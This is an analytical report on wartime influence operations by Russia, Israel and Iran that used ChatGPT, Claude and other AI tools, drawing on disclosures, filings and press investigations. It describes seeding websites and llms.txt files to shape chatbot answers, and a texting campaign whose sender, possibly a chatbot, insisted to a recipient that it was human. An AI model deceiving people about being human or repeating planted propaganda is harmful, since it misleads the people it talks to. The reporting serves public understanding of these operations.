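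Real newspapers published articles by No Bell, the operation behind "Dr Manuel Godsin". OpenAI investigated after a tip from Meta and banned one ChatGPT account, which it thought was likely in Russia. The account's user mostly wrote to ChatGPT in English, but sometimes pasted in Russian instructions from someone described as a manager. These included edits and detailed comments on drafts, so a person edited at least some of the articles before they reached a newspaper. The operation's name comes from an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize. The user told ChatGPT that the article was meant to annoy Donald Trump's team.

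OpenAI found 53 articles under Godsin's name, including one in South Africa's Sunday Independent. A photograph supposedly of Godsin also appeared on the profile of a law student from St Petersburg. The operation often covered subjects that an African editor might want anyway. Three articles accused the German arms maker Rheinmetall of using a South African subsidiary to get around export controls, and the user also generated material about court cases involving British soldiers in Kenya. Other articles dealt with the war directly, including one on a Ghanaian website that attacked Zelensky for refusing a truce. Its prose was slightly garbled because someone had deleted the dashes from ChatGPT's version.

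The Facebook pages that supported the articles posed as local news outlets. One, "Kenya Watchtower", was originally called "Farmtown5", so the operators had probably bought it from an unrelated supplier. Some pages listed administrators in Ukraine as well as Russia, but their content praised Russia and attacked Ukraine, so location proves little on its own. Meta removed the pages.

OpenAI matched some of the published articles to the user's ChatGPT account, but did not say that ChatGPT had written all 53. It also did not explain how the articles had reached the editors or say how many people read them. Even so, No Bell is the best example from this war of model-written text getting past professional editors. How much ChatGPT contributed to that is less clear, because someone who could instruct it in English might have written passable articles without it.

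### The International Burke Institute

The International Burke Institute, which OpenAI exposed in August 2026, relied on the names of real scholars. By July its website, then about 17 months old, listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. The Council on Foreign Relations found at least three of its own current and former experts on the list, none of whom had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being a partner. The site also put the wrong author's name on some of the articles it had copied from elsewhere. It attributed one, on migration, to an Australian professor of food science.

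The operators used ChatGPT for posts advertising the institute's site on five platforms, and told it to remove any hint that the writer was Russian. OpenAI found that its models had not written the site's articles or its country reports, which were based on the institute's index of national sovereignty and were harsh about France, Germany and the European Union. CFR overstates ChatGPT's role in its summary of the case, where it says that the operators used ChatGPT to build the institute, "complete with papers" and the index.

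They also worked on Telegram channels. One operator had ChatGPT write German posts for a channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), which attacked Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey. These channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each, far more than the institute's own accounts. One of them posed as an American outlet and promised readers, in garbled English, "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

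After OpenAI shared its findings, Meta took down related activity on Facebook and Instagram. According to CFR, Meta also found that the operators had tried to upload fake papers by made-up authors to real academic websites. OpenAI did not identify who employed the ChatGPT users.

### Dark Clark

The operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 under the name Dark Clark was mainly meant to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators, who were in Russia, ran a research institute called the Social Research Center through an invented director, Mia Clark. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. The operators recruited people in Latin America to interview experts and write reports, and these employees apparently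 did not know they were working for Russians.

OpenAI had to establish that the operators controlled the centre and were not just watching it or boasting about it. The best evidence, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, was that the operators discussed pay scales and whom to hire and fire in reports they wrote with ChatGPT. Most of what the centre published seems to have been its employees' own work. OpenAI called the centre the most complex front organisation it had disrupted in two and a half years.

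According to Antoniuk, the operators also used ChatGPT to forge documents that looked like leaks and to script fake recordings. Some of these forgeries later appeared online. In Ecuador, the operation spread a recording in which the Ukrainian consul seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In March, fact-checkers at Lupa Media rejected a claim that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. Another recording appeared in Bolivia during anti-government protests in May, in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this.

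A denial shows that officials thought a rumour worth answering, but not how many people believed it. OpenAI placed Dark Clark in Category 5 because of a different episode, described in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operators told their superiors that they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian independence movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews, and some Ukrainian nationalists still admire him. A Peruvian newspaper reported on one of the events, and a Polish news site picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting that anyone who professed support for Bandera be barred from entering the country.

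Other people can check much of this, since the newspaper reported the school event and the politician responded publicly. But the claim that a fake email caused the event comes from the operators, who also took credit for events that, according to OpenAI, they had nothing to do with. OpenAI evidently believed them in this case. Even if their account is true, the story spread because a school, two news outlets and a politician each reacted to the one before. The rating is based on the politician's response, and doesn't mean that any policy changed or that many people heard the story.

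The operators used ChatGPT for some forgeries but mostly to write reports to an unidentified superior. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that "these Russian underlings" had wanted a shortcut, like anyone else who uses AI at work, and that the shortcut had helped get them caught.

OpenAI did not name the superior or attribute the operation to any part of the Russian state. However, the operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more than about any other organisation in Russia. Politology reportedly took over influence work from the Wagner Group and its late head, Yevgeny Prigozhin. Johnson describes the operators as particularly interested in Politology, while Antoniuk treats their questions as evidence of a connection. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, adds that Russia's foreign intelligence service,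 the SVR, has reportedly taken control of Prigozhin's old network. The operation may therefore be linked to the SVR, but the evidence is weak because people ask chatbots about rivals and clients as well as their own employers.

### What the models did and what people did

In most of these campaigns, language models did routine writing such as comments, translations, advertisements and reports. To reach an audience, people recruited influencers, got articles into newspapers, hired researchers and deceived schools. The main exception is CopyCop, whose software seems to have published articles on its websites without human involvement. Few readers shared them.

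Managers in Moscow can't easily see what people in La Paz or Nairobi think, so they depend on reports from their staff. According to Recorded Future, leaked documents that the Washington Post described in 2024 show Russian operators collecting engagement figures to convince Kremlin officials that their work was effective. An operator who uses a language model to write more impressive reports may persuade Russian officials to keep funding them, even if the work doesn't change any foreign reader's mind.

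OpenAI's ratings of the campaigns rose over the period. Bad Grammar and Doppelganger were in Category 2 or below in 2024. In 2026 the Burke Institute and the accounts linked to Rybar were in Category 3, No Bell in Category 4 and Dark Clark in Category 5. The later campaigns put more effort into getting their material taken up by people the public already trusted, and this fits the ratings better than improvements in the models do. Dark Clark used ChatGPT mainly for paperwork, and its method was older than ChatGPT. OpenAI compared it to a Russian operation of 2020 that posed as an independent news outlet. Six or seven cases are too few to settle why the ratings rose.

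Who paid for these campaigns is the least documented part of the record. Apart from CopyCop, the cases have been traced only to accounts in Russia, a probable marketing firm or an unidentified boss. The Russian state probably had something to do with at least some of them, since they repeat its positions on Ukraine at some expense and for little visible profit. But this inference rests on motive, and a businessman hoping for a ministry contract could have run the same campaign as one who already had it.

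### Ukraine's own use

Ukraine's best-known use of AI in wartime communication is Victoria Shi, an AI-generated spokesperson that the foreign ministry introduced in May 2024 to deliver consular announcements on video. The ministry modelled its appearance and voice on the singer Rosalie Nombre and said from the start that the figure was artificial. It also said that its staff write and check the statements and use AI only to present them.

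If people write Victoria Shi's statements, as Ukraine's foreign ministry says, then she is a case of video generation rather than language model use. She is also a case of public diplomacy, because the ministry speaks in its own name. But the ministry's claim about who writes the statements should be treated like any other government's account of its own conduct. It would be very hard to tell from the text of a short consular notice whether a person or a language model wrote it.

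The number of exposed campaigns on each side is a poor measure of how much the Russian and Ukrainian governments use language models. Recorded Future's work on CopyCop followed a single Russian network. OpenAI's reports on influence operations cover deception, so they would not include a Ukrainian official who used ChatGPT to translate a signed appeal for weapons or a rebuttal of a Russian claim. OpenAI also bars users in Russia, while a Ukrainian official can be an ordinary customer.

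A claim that Ukraine ran a covert campaign would need the same proof as a claim that Russia did. Fake accounts and invented journalists would be just as deceptive if Ukraine used them, even though it is defending itself against an invasion.

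## Israeli campaigns over Gaza and Iran

Investigators have rarely identified who paid for Russia's campaigns. They know more about who paid for Israel's, mainly because the Israeli government has hired American firms, which must disclose the work under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). But Israel's earliest documented campaign was covert, and journalists had to identify the client themselves.

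### Stoic

Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs hired the Tel Aviv marketing firm Stoic after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, according to The Week's *Israel targets US in secret influence campaign*, which summarizes reports in the New York Times and Haaretz. The influence campaign mainly targeted Black Democratic members of Congress and young progressives, while many Democrats were questioning American military support for Israel.

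Michigan Public's *How Israel tried to use AI to covertly sway Americans about Gaza* describes five websites that the watchdog FakeReporter tied to the firm. One labelled American universities "safe" or "unsafe" for Jewish students, and another argued against a Palestinian state. A third focused on the historic East African slave trade, in which some of the slavers were Muslim. Miriyam Aouragh, an anthropologist at the University of Westminster, thought such campaigns aimed to divide Black Americans from Palestinians.

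Fake accounts posted the model-written comments, sometimes under lawmakers' posts. The accounts had more than 40,000 followers across X, Facebook and Instagram, according to Arab News' *Israel ran secret influence campaign targeting US lawmakers* (2024), but many of the followers appeared to be bots. OpenAI banned Stoic, and Meta removed its Facebook and Instagram profiles, saying it acted before they gained an audience among real people.

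Stoic did not answer NPR's questions. In his denial, the minister, Amichai Chikli, accused FakeReporter of slandering Israel and its soldiers. Michael Oren, a former Israeli ambassador to Washington, called for an investigation and complained that the campaign damaged Israel in wartime.

### The Clock Tower X contract

Brad Parscale's firm, Clock Tower X, registered as an agent of Israel on 18 September 2025. Its client is Israel's Foreign Ministry, which works through the government's advertising agency and then Havas.

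Under the first contract, Responsible Statecraft reported, the firm had to make at least 80 per cent of the content suit Gen Z, Americans in their teens and twenties, and achieve at least 50 million impressions (single showings on a screen) a month. It also had to produce "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". GPT is the type of language model behind ChatGPT. The firm agreed to use MarketBrew AI, software that predicts how search engines will rank a page. The Washington Examiner found that Israel would judge the work partly by "sentiment movement" among the people it reached, a more demanding test than impressions.

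The stated purpose was to combat antisemitism. But a Foreign Ministry official told Time magazine that Israel also wanted to stop losing support among young conservatives, according to Ynet's *Israel hired Trump's former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026). Parscale agreed that this was one of the goals. The two aims overlap less than the filings suggest, since much of the material was about the war in Gaza, and someone can oppose both the war and antisemitism.

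Published figures for the contract vary because it kept growing. The first version was worth $6 million and ran to the end of 2025, according to Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches and ChatGPT* (2025). A filing of 26 December raised the value to $9 million, according to Poulson's *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*. By May 2026 the firm had received more than $15 million, and its June payment schedule added $31.5 million. Together these come to about $46.5 million, the figure in Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots*, published that July. If Drop Site added these two amounts, its total combines past payments with scheduled ones.

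Most of the early money went to other companies. The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* traced $13 million in payments to Republican digital strategists and other allies of Parscale in the May filing. About $6 million went to SparkFire, an AI chatbot company, and just under $5 million went to a firm run by the strategist Mike Shields for polling, advertising and similar work. More than $500,000 paid for advertising with a subsidiary of Salem Media, a conservative Christian broadcaster where Parscale is chief strategy officer. The original contract had called for integrating Israel's messages into Salem's output. Salem's chief executive, David Santrella, replied that its hosts say what they think and don't read from anyone's script.

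The Intercept puts Israel's whole public diplomacy budget at $730 million for 2026, up from $150 million the year before. The government had reason to worry about its support in the United States, where 57 per cent of Republicans under 50 had an unfavourable opinion of Israel in a March 2026 Pew poll.

### The websites and the war with Iran

By spring 2026 Clock Tower X was running at least 11 websites. Allyvia covers the military alliance, Econora covers trade, Innovascope covers technology, Culturavia covers religious and cultural ties, and Justorium covers law. Paxpoint presents Israel as seeking peace. Fact Signal and Feeding You Fiction present themselves as fact-checkers, and Cognitura calls itself a "research and education platform" on how radical groups recruit. Compassion Pulse publishes stories of suffering that reflect badly on Israel's enemies. The newest site, The Truth About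 Iran, appeared around the time of the war.

Drop Site describes one of the articles as claiming that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organisations, and another as casting doubt on the killing of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian girl, by the Israeli military. Justorium argued that editors had manipulated Wikipedia's articles on Gaza.

Few people seem to see this material. Most of the sites get a few hundred visitors a month, according to Drop Site, and when Poulson checked the associated YouTube channel, Allies for Peace, its most popular video had about 8,900 views. The sites were aimed at chatbots, though, and Drop Site got two chatbots to cite them. The Washington Examiner tried three others without success. It is unclear from the "GPT framing" clause whether people or models write the articles.

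Within days of the US and Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026, the network was publishing articles claiming that Iranians had celebrated the strikes and saw "the possibility of liberation" in them, according to *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (Shaw, 2026). One article presented the bombing of Iran's Interior Ministry as an advance for human rights. Others linked anti-war protesters to funding networks connected with the Chinese Communist Party, or treated the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, as the inevitable end of a conflict that Iran had begun in 1979. The Washington Examiner counted hundreds of pages of articles in the first weeks.

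Some later material was more cautious. In an Allyvia article that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in June, the writer added "if accurate" when reporting allegations that a Chinese company had supplied parts for Iran's air defences.

In April the firm also emailed subscribers to The Truth About Iran, asking them to share a new advertisement with their friends. The email presented the war as a matter of American security and warned of consequences for anyone who would "mess with America". Clock Tower X (2026) filed the email with the Justice Department the following month. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the firm was filing new material about every other day in July.

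### "Friends for Peace"

In November 2025 Americans began to receive text messages from strangers with ordinary first names who said they belonged to "Partners in Peace". In mid-December the senders began calling the group "Friends for Peace". By summer 2026 they had sent millions of texts, according to Ynet's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, and were asking people what they thought of the peace talks with Iran.

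Responsible Statecraft's *Mysterious 'peace' groups are sending Americans pro-Israel texts* describes one such conversation. On 7 January, "John" asked Jessica, a mother in Alabama, for her views on Israel. She was sceptical of the American relationship with Israel and hesitated to reply. John offered a "listening ear", and they exchanged messages for three days. When Jessica said she got much of her news from X, John warned her that networks of accounts were posing as civilians in Gaza. He then sent her an Allies for Peace video which claimed that scenes of bombing and starvation in Gaza were fabricated.

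Other recipients had similar conversations. The sender asked for an opinion or a news source, responded to the answer and then offered a pro-Israel argument, often with a link to one of Clock Tower X's videos or websites. When one man asked "Tom" for his sources, "Tom" sent him to Allyvia. Many of the people Responsible Statecraft identified were sceptical of Israel, but it could not find out how the campaign had chosen them or obtained their numbers.

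Few recipients understood who was writing. One student in Indiana thought he might be messaging an Israeli man. Others thought the texts came from the National Collegiate Honors Council, an American educational body with an unrelated programme called Partners in Peace, and telephoned it. In one conversation the sender admitted that the group used different names. In another, the sender acknowledged support from Clock Tower X "on behalf of the State of Israel". The linked websites also disclosed this sponsorship at the bottom.

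The texts alone do not prove that a language model wrote them. Megan Iorio, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, noticed that some senders summarised what the recipient had just written and then seemed to pick a question or comment from a prepared list. She thought such a sender could be a fairly basic chatbot, or a person using software to choose or generate replies. Beth Surdut, an artist who received a text in June, also noticed the sender rephrasing her own words. When she wrote that she didn't think she was talking to a real person, the sender tried to persuade her that she was.

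The better evidence comes from SparkFire, the company behind the texts. It sells a service called the flywheel that uses AI to send people personalised messages, analyse their replies and target later messages at them. The Journal reported that SparkFire had received $6.5 million for the Israeli work by mid-May 2026. A SparkFire spokesperson said that "human team members are involved throughout the conversation process". A model could still have written most of the messages, and the statement leaves open how many a person checked before they were sent. The company also boasts that 45 per cent of conversations end in a "conversion", but this marketing claim doesn't measure whether people changed their opinions.

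This campaign comes closest of the Israeli campaigns to the conversational propaganda that some researchers fear. It also cost much more than they might expect. The $6.5 million went to a commercial supplier, and the campaign still needed phone numbers, links and some human staff.

### The Hanover Institute

In August 2026 another contractor for Israel, the American advertising firm Piro, began publishing reports under the name of the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. Israel pays Piro through Havas. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) counted 124 reports and more than 560,000 words in nine days. Each headline is a question, as in the Hanover Institute's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026), which concludes that leading chatbots show measurable bias against racial, ethnic and religious groups.

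404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* ran three of the articles through Pangram, an AI detection tool, which classified all three as entirely AI-written except for their bibliographies. The sample is small and such tools make mistakes, but the odd prose also suggests AI writing. For example, an article disputing that Israel had a policy of starvation in Gaza contains the sentence "The reframe is the denominator."

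The output makes it even more plausible that AI was used for the writing, though the nine-day span is probably misleading. The article on chatbot bias is dated 25 June, with an update dated 6 August, so Piro seems to have prepared at least some of the material before the launch. Havas's first invoice for Piro's work, dated April, is for $900,000 and covers audience research, scriptwriting, distribution planning and content production. A second invoice adds $100,000 for two months' work.

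Piro also seems to have written for chatbots. The site has an llms.txt file, which makes its pages easier for language models to read. Piro also sells a service called AI Story Optimization, which promises companies more influence over what chatbots tell customers about them. No public document shows that Israel told Piro to use that service for the Hanover Institute, so the purpose is an inference, though a strong one.

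None of the articles has a named author. Piro did not answer 404 Media, but the Hanover Institute defends the practice on its website. It argues that readers should judge the sources instead of the writer, that the subject attracts harassment, and that a notice on every page names the firm responsible. The articles list real sources but don't link to them, which weakens the first argument and makes half a million words hard to check.

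### Where disclosure stops working

Parscale told the Washington Examiner that it had not "uncovered" anything, because Clock Tower X's public filings already described the websites. He confirmed that the sites were meant to affect search engines and chatbots, and said it was ethical to make sure these systems held accurate information. He rejected the term "foreign influence campaign" and said the facts his firm published agreed with American policy. According to Calcalist's *Israel's new influence campaign brings AI into the battle for American opinion*, Israel's allies also say the country has to answer campaigns by Iran and by pro-Palestinian groups.

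The defence is reasonable for the websites, because their notices let a curious reader identify the sponsor in a few seconds. Neither Stoic's sites nor the front institute run by Russia's Dark Clark operation had such notices. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) still objects that the Hanover Institute looks like a real think tank at a glance and has only a small disclaimer at the bottom of the page.

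A chatbot can remove that protection without anyone intending it. The Intercept pointed out that someone who reads a chatbot's answer based on Allyvia sees the notice only after asking for the source, opening the page and scrolling down. Clock Tower X built the sites with chatbots in mind, so it could have put the sponsor's name in the first sentence of each article, where a model would be more likely to repeat it.

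Disclosure notices can also be lost when supporters pass a message on. In June the firm emailed supporters a short paragraph on why Israel was a crucial ally and asked them to "pass along these exact points" to three people. The copy the firm filed includes the required notice (Clock Tower X, 2026), but someone who hears the points in conversation doesn't see the notice and hears them only as an acquaintance's opinion.

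Parscale's defence is weakest for the text messages. Asked whether Friends for Peace was a real organisation, he replied, "What do you define as a real organization?" A specialist in FARA told Responsible Statecraft that, if Clock Tower X was behind the texts, the texts themselves should have included the disclosure. A contract on file in Washington helps only recipients who know which firm to look up. For those who never learned who the sponsor was, the conversations were covert and meet the definition of an influence operation, even though the payments behind them are public. This is true whether John was a person or a model, though a model lets one firm hold far more such conversations at once.

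Paid influencers raise the same problem even when no language model is involved. After the United States and Iran reached a deal on 17 June 2026, an American official noticed nearly identical criticism of it from several pro-Trump influencers, Time reported. Three people told the magazine that Parscale's campaign had given influencers suggested wording in private group chats and paid them according to their reach. Parscale says he did not hire influencers for Israel and never took part in any effort to undermine Trump. Eyal Yakoby, one of the influencers named, said he was paid to fight antisemitism and had never promoted a view he didn't already hold. The matching posts show coordination, but not that Israel ordered the criticism.

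### PRISONBREAK

Israel may also have run a covert online campaign aimed at Iranians. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, gave the name PRISONBREAK to a network of more than 50 fake X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly all the accounts were created in 2023 but had published 99.5 per cent of their posts since January 2025. They posted mostly from desktop computers and during Middle Eastern working hours, which suggests a professional team.

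Their posts closely followed the Israeli attacks of June 2025. When the bombing began, the accounts shared supposed footage of military vehicles exploding in Iran. Two days later they told Iranians to withdraw their savings, and from 20 June they encouraged people to shout "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies at eight each evening.

On 23 June Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. The strikes lasted from 11:17 to 12:18 local time. At 12:05 one of the accounts posted a video of the prison entrance exploding. The video was AI-generated, but several international news organisations republished it as real. At 12:36 the network began telling people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates, and assured them that the area was safe. The strikes killed 80 people, according to the Iranian authorities.

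Nobody stormed the prison, and most of the posts calling for it got almost no response, though one with a professionally edited video had 46,000 views. The balcony videos had between 20,000 and 60,000 views each, partly because the network placed its posts in large X discussion groups and possibly also because it paid for promotion.

The campaign used AI mainly for pictures and video. Besides the Evin clip, the network shared a fake performance in which three Iranian singers, who had been imprisoned for supporting protests, sang new lyrics calling for revolution. Fittarelli and colleagues identified AI mostly from visual errors, such as misshapen bodies and a tattoo that moved. They did not show that a language model wrote any of the posts, so PRISONBREAK is evidence of AI-assisted propaganda in wartime but not, so far, of a state using a language model.

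The Citizen Lab had high confidence that the accounts were fake and coordinated, but was less sure who ran them. It judged an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, the most likely operator. It gave the United States a medium-high likelihood and thought any other government unlikely. Its main evidence was the timing of the Evin video, which suggested that whoever made it probably knew about the strike in advance. This evidence is good but not conclusive, since the video appeared 48 minutes after the first reported explosion and the researchers accept that a skilled team could conceivably have made it in that time. They also noted that Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, had reposted the video, but this adds little because the video also fooled many journalists.

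X holds the account data that might settle the question. The Citizen Lab sent the company a list of the accounts on 30 September 2025 and had received no reply when it published its findings two weeks later.

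## Iranian and American campaigns, and other wars

Iran was running fake accounts on Facebook and Twitter by 2010, more than a decade before ChatGPT. After the 2009 protests, it recruited thousands of people trained in blogging and design and set up accounts that hid the state's role, according to Tuquero (2026) of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Iranian operators who use language models are therefore adding them to work they already know how to do. One large network seems to have run its campaign during the 2026 war without a language model.

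### Storm-2035

Storm-2035 is Microsoft's name for an Iranian operation that ran websites posing as news outlets. OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024) describes how the operators used ChatGPT to write articles of 700 to 900 words for five such sites, some posing as progressive and some as conservative. They also used it to write short comments in English and Spanish for more than a dozen fake personas on X and one on Instagram. The main subjects included Gaza, the American presidential election and Israel's presence at the Olympics. The operators mixed in posts about beauty and fashion, possibly to make the personas look like ordinary people.

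Few real people responded to the operation. After Microsoft exposed it, one user asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that the exposure proved Iran's cyber operations had more impact than Russia's or China's. OpenAI never found the article online.

The operation came back after the ban. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) reported five more accounts, four of which were used only to write for Storm-2035. The fifth was used to write French texts for a Storm-2035 website and English articles for the International Union of Virtual Media, an Iranian operation that Reuters had exposed in 2018. Investigators had treated the two operations as separate and learned only from the account logs that they shared at least one operator. The new accounts did no better than the old ones. One X account that posted their text had 157 followers and followed 895 others, and OpenAI put the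 activity at the low end of Category 2 on the Breakout Scale.

The user who worked for both operations apparently reworded ChatGPT's articles, by hand or with another program, before publishing them, possibly to avoid detection. The published versions would therefore not show the model's original wording. Some of the other users asked ChatGPT for help with propaganda only occasionally and more often wanted materials for teaching English and Spanish. People who teach English can write a tweet in English, so the model probably saved them time more than it gave them a new ability.

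OpenAI traced these accounts to Iran but didn't say which part of the government, if any, employed their users.

### Bogus Bylines

An operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 under the name Bogus Bylines was much more successful because its operators wrote for editors. The operators, who appeared to be in Iran, invented seven journalists, most of them supposedly American. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) describes how they had ChatGPT check and revise articles and write letters pitching them to small and medium-sized online outlets. They wrote their prompts in Persian.

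About a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. Most concerned the conflict between the United States and Iran, and the number rose after the war began. OpenAI did not name the outlets, but The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI* identified several of them from the bylines. "Noah Lamington" had written for International Policy Digest about a revolt in Israel's parliament. "Ericka Feusier" had published on Eurasia Review and Common Dreams, often about insecurity in Iraq or unemployment in America.

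One outlet had nearly two million followers on Facebook, but far fewer people may have read the articles. Johnson notes that the stories often drew few comments or shares.

The same operators had ChatGPT write social media comments in English and Persian, which they often posted only minutes apart. More than two dozen times, they posted a series of hostile replies to posts by Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based in Britain. The comments usually got a few likes, many of them from the operation's own accounts. OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2.

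This is about the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the public record, because one group used one company's models for both kinds of work. It supports Ben Nimmo's view that the audience depends on who passes the material on. But a thousand-word article and a one-line insult differ in more than who published them, so the comparison can't isolate the outlet's effect.

According to Iran Journal, the operators measured their success in internal reports by counting the views of the posts they had commented on. An unread comment under a video with a million views would therefore count as a million views. OpenAI called the figures misleading.

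OpenAI could not say who was behind the operation, though it resembled the work of a company that runs influence campaigns for paying clients. One of the invented journalists, "Michael Harrison", had already appeared in an Iranian campaign that Meta stopped in March 2026. That campaign included 294 Instagram accounts, according to Tuquero. The Record's *Iranian influence operation using fake personas to deceive US Instagram users disrupted* describes personas, each with a detailed life story and several AI-generated photographs, that befriended American users before raising politics.

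OpenAI had banned all the Bogus Bylines accounts by August 2026, but the latest article appeared in October. It may have been waiting in an editor's queue, or the operators may have continued without ChatGPT. They could have done so, since OpenAI compared the seven fake journalists to "Alice Donovan", whom a Russian campaign invented in 2017, before ChatGPT existed. ChatGPT made it easier for Persian speakers to produce long, fluent English articles, but editors still had to accept them.

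### Iranian state propagandists and Claude

The strongest evidence linking the Iranian state to a language model comes from Anthropic. Its September 2026 report, which covers roughly the previous eight months, lists "state propaganda institutions" among the users the company caught misusing Claude. DiResta writes that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to help write their doctrine on influence campaigns and plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. According to Bezhan, in *Anthropic Disrupts Iran's Use Of Claude To Spread Propaganda, Spy On Dissidents*, the company also disrupted Iranian attempts to spy on dissidents and ethnic minorities.

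The two propaganda tasks concerned a doctrine, which is an internal document, and a state funeral, which is a public event that a government stages in its own name. Neither resembles the flood of fake comments that people usually imagine. The case suggests that officials valued the model for planning and drafting, and the operators of several Russian campaigns used ChatGPT in the same way. The case can't show how common such work is, because Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases it had found.

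### The accounts that switched to the war

In *From Texas to Tehran*, Murray and Linvill (2026) studied at least 62 fake accounts that they link to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that protects Iran's government. One group posted in Spanish and claimed to be from Texas, California, Venezuela or Chile. The other posted in English and claimed to be Scottish, English or Irish. Murray and Linvill work at Clemson University, whose Media Forensics Hub exposed a similar network of false British accounts in 2024.

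Before the war, the Scottish accounts called for independence and those posing as Latinas attacked American immigration enforcement. In *How Iran-linked social media accounts faked Irish and Scottish profiles* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026), Ella Murray says that real Scottish and Irish people talked to the accounts. Within 24 hours of the first strikes on 28 February, accounts in the network were posting about the war. They praised the dead Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, as a martyr and shared footage of Iranian attacks.

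The accounts on X produced 59,403 original posts, The Jerusalem Post reported. The study found "no sign" that a language model had written them, although their number and the sudden change of subject could suggest automation. Some posts contained errors typical of people. An account posing as British copied another account's post and left a Persian character at the start of a hashtag, apparently because someone had been switching between keyboards.

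The total is also small enough that a modest office could have produced it with ordinary staff. The 47 accounts on X averaged about 1,260 posts each. A person writing ten posts a day for one account would reach that number in about four months, and some of these accounts had been building a following for years. Darren Linvill told Tuquero that such campaigns create their accounts "by hand" and work their way into particular communities.

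Volume, coordination and AI-generated pictures are not good evidence that a language model wrote a network's posts. Many of this network's profile photographs were stolen or AI-generated, and some accounts posted an AI-generated image of a wrecked American base, but a person can write the caption for a generated picture. Analysts who assumed that a model wrote the posts would credit it with any following the network won in Scotland, which seems to have come from patient human work.

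It is also unsafe to assume that people wrote the posts without a language model. A short post offers few clues about how it was written, and the stray Persian character shows only that a person handled one of them. Recorded Future treats the network as part of Storm-2035 and points out that OpenAI had earlier caught that operation using ChatGPT to write for different personas in different languages. The network's themes overlap with those of the ChatGPT accounts OpenAI banned in 2024, which also wrote about Scottish independence, Venezuela and the rights of Latinos in the United States.

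If Recorded Future is right, the operators may have stopped using the model after the bans, used it for only a few posts or rewritten what it produced. Two separate teams may also have worked on the same themes. The public evidence doesn't settle this. It shows generated images in the 2026 posts, but ChatGPT use only in the earlier operation.

The assumption that AI is behind Iranian propaganda is also politically useful. In March 2026 President Trump said that Iran was now using "disinformation plus AI". Emerson Brooking, who studies influence operations at the Atlantic Council, told Tuquero that the White House seemed increasingly determined to connect any setback in the war with Iranian disinformation. Brooking considered Iran's covert material biased but "rarely wholly invented". Many of the accounts that spread false claims about the war have not been linked to Iran's government.

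### Text and video in Iran's war propaganda

In July 2026, Recorded Future judged that AI's clearest strategic benefit to Iran had been in information warfare. Nearly all its examples are images, video or sound. The best known are the "Lego" videos by a group called Explosive Media, which mock Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, with toy figures and an AI-generated rapper. The group told the New Yorker that it could make a two-minute video in about 24 hours. Iranian diplomats, whose accounts drew nearly a billion views in 50 days, posted AI-generated memes. Other people circulated an AI-generated video of the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire.

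The assessment also describes 47 fake accounts that posted videos of American military funerals and weeping soldiers. Cyabra, a company that studies fake accounts, thought hundreds of these videos probably came from two or three prompts. This is good evidence of mass production with little effort, but of video rather than text.

The assessment has much less on text. Its example of a language model writing for an influence operation is OpenAI's earlier finding about Storm-2035. Its evidence of more recent use mostly concerns hackers. One Iranian group gave Google's Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona likely to win that person's trust. The purpose of this state-linked deception was to break into an account or a computer, not to change anyone's opinion of the war. Explosive Media may also use a language model for its scripts and lyrics, though Recorded Future reports no evidence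 of this.

The state's role in the videos is also uncertain. Explosive Media calls itself independent and student-run, but its representative told the BBC that the Iranian government was a "customer". Tasnim, a news agency that the IRGC controls, republished the videos almost as soon as they appeared. Recorded Future concludes that the government probably backed the messages even if it didn't make the videos. It adds that Iran's internet blackouts greatly limit what outsiders can learn about its use of AI.

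Iranian state media broadcast AI-generated footage of a pro-government crowd, but people also dismissed photographs of real wartime rallies in Tehran as AI-generated, even after checks had confirmed the photographs were authentic.

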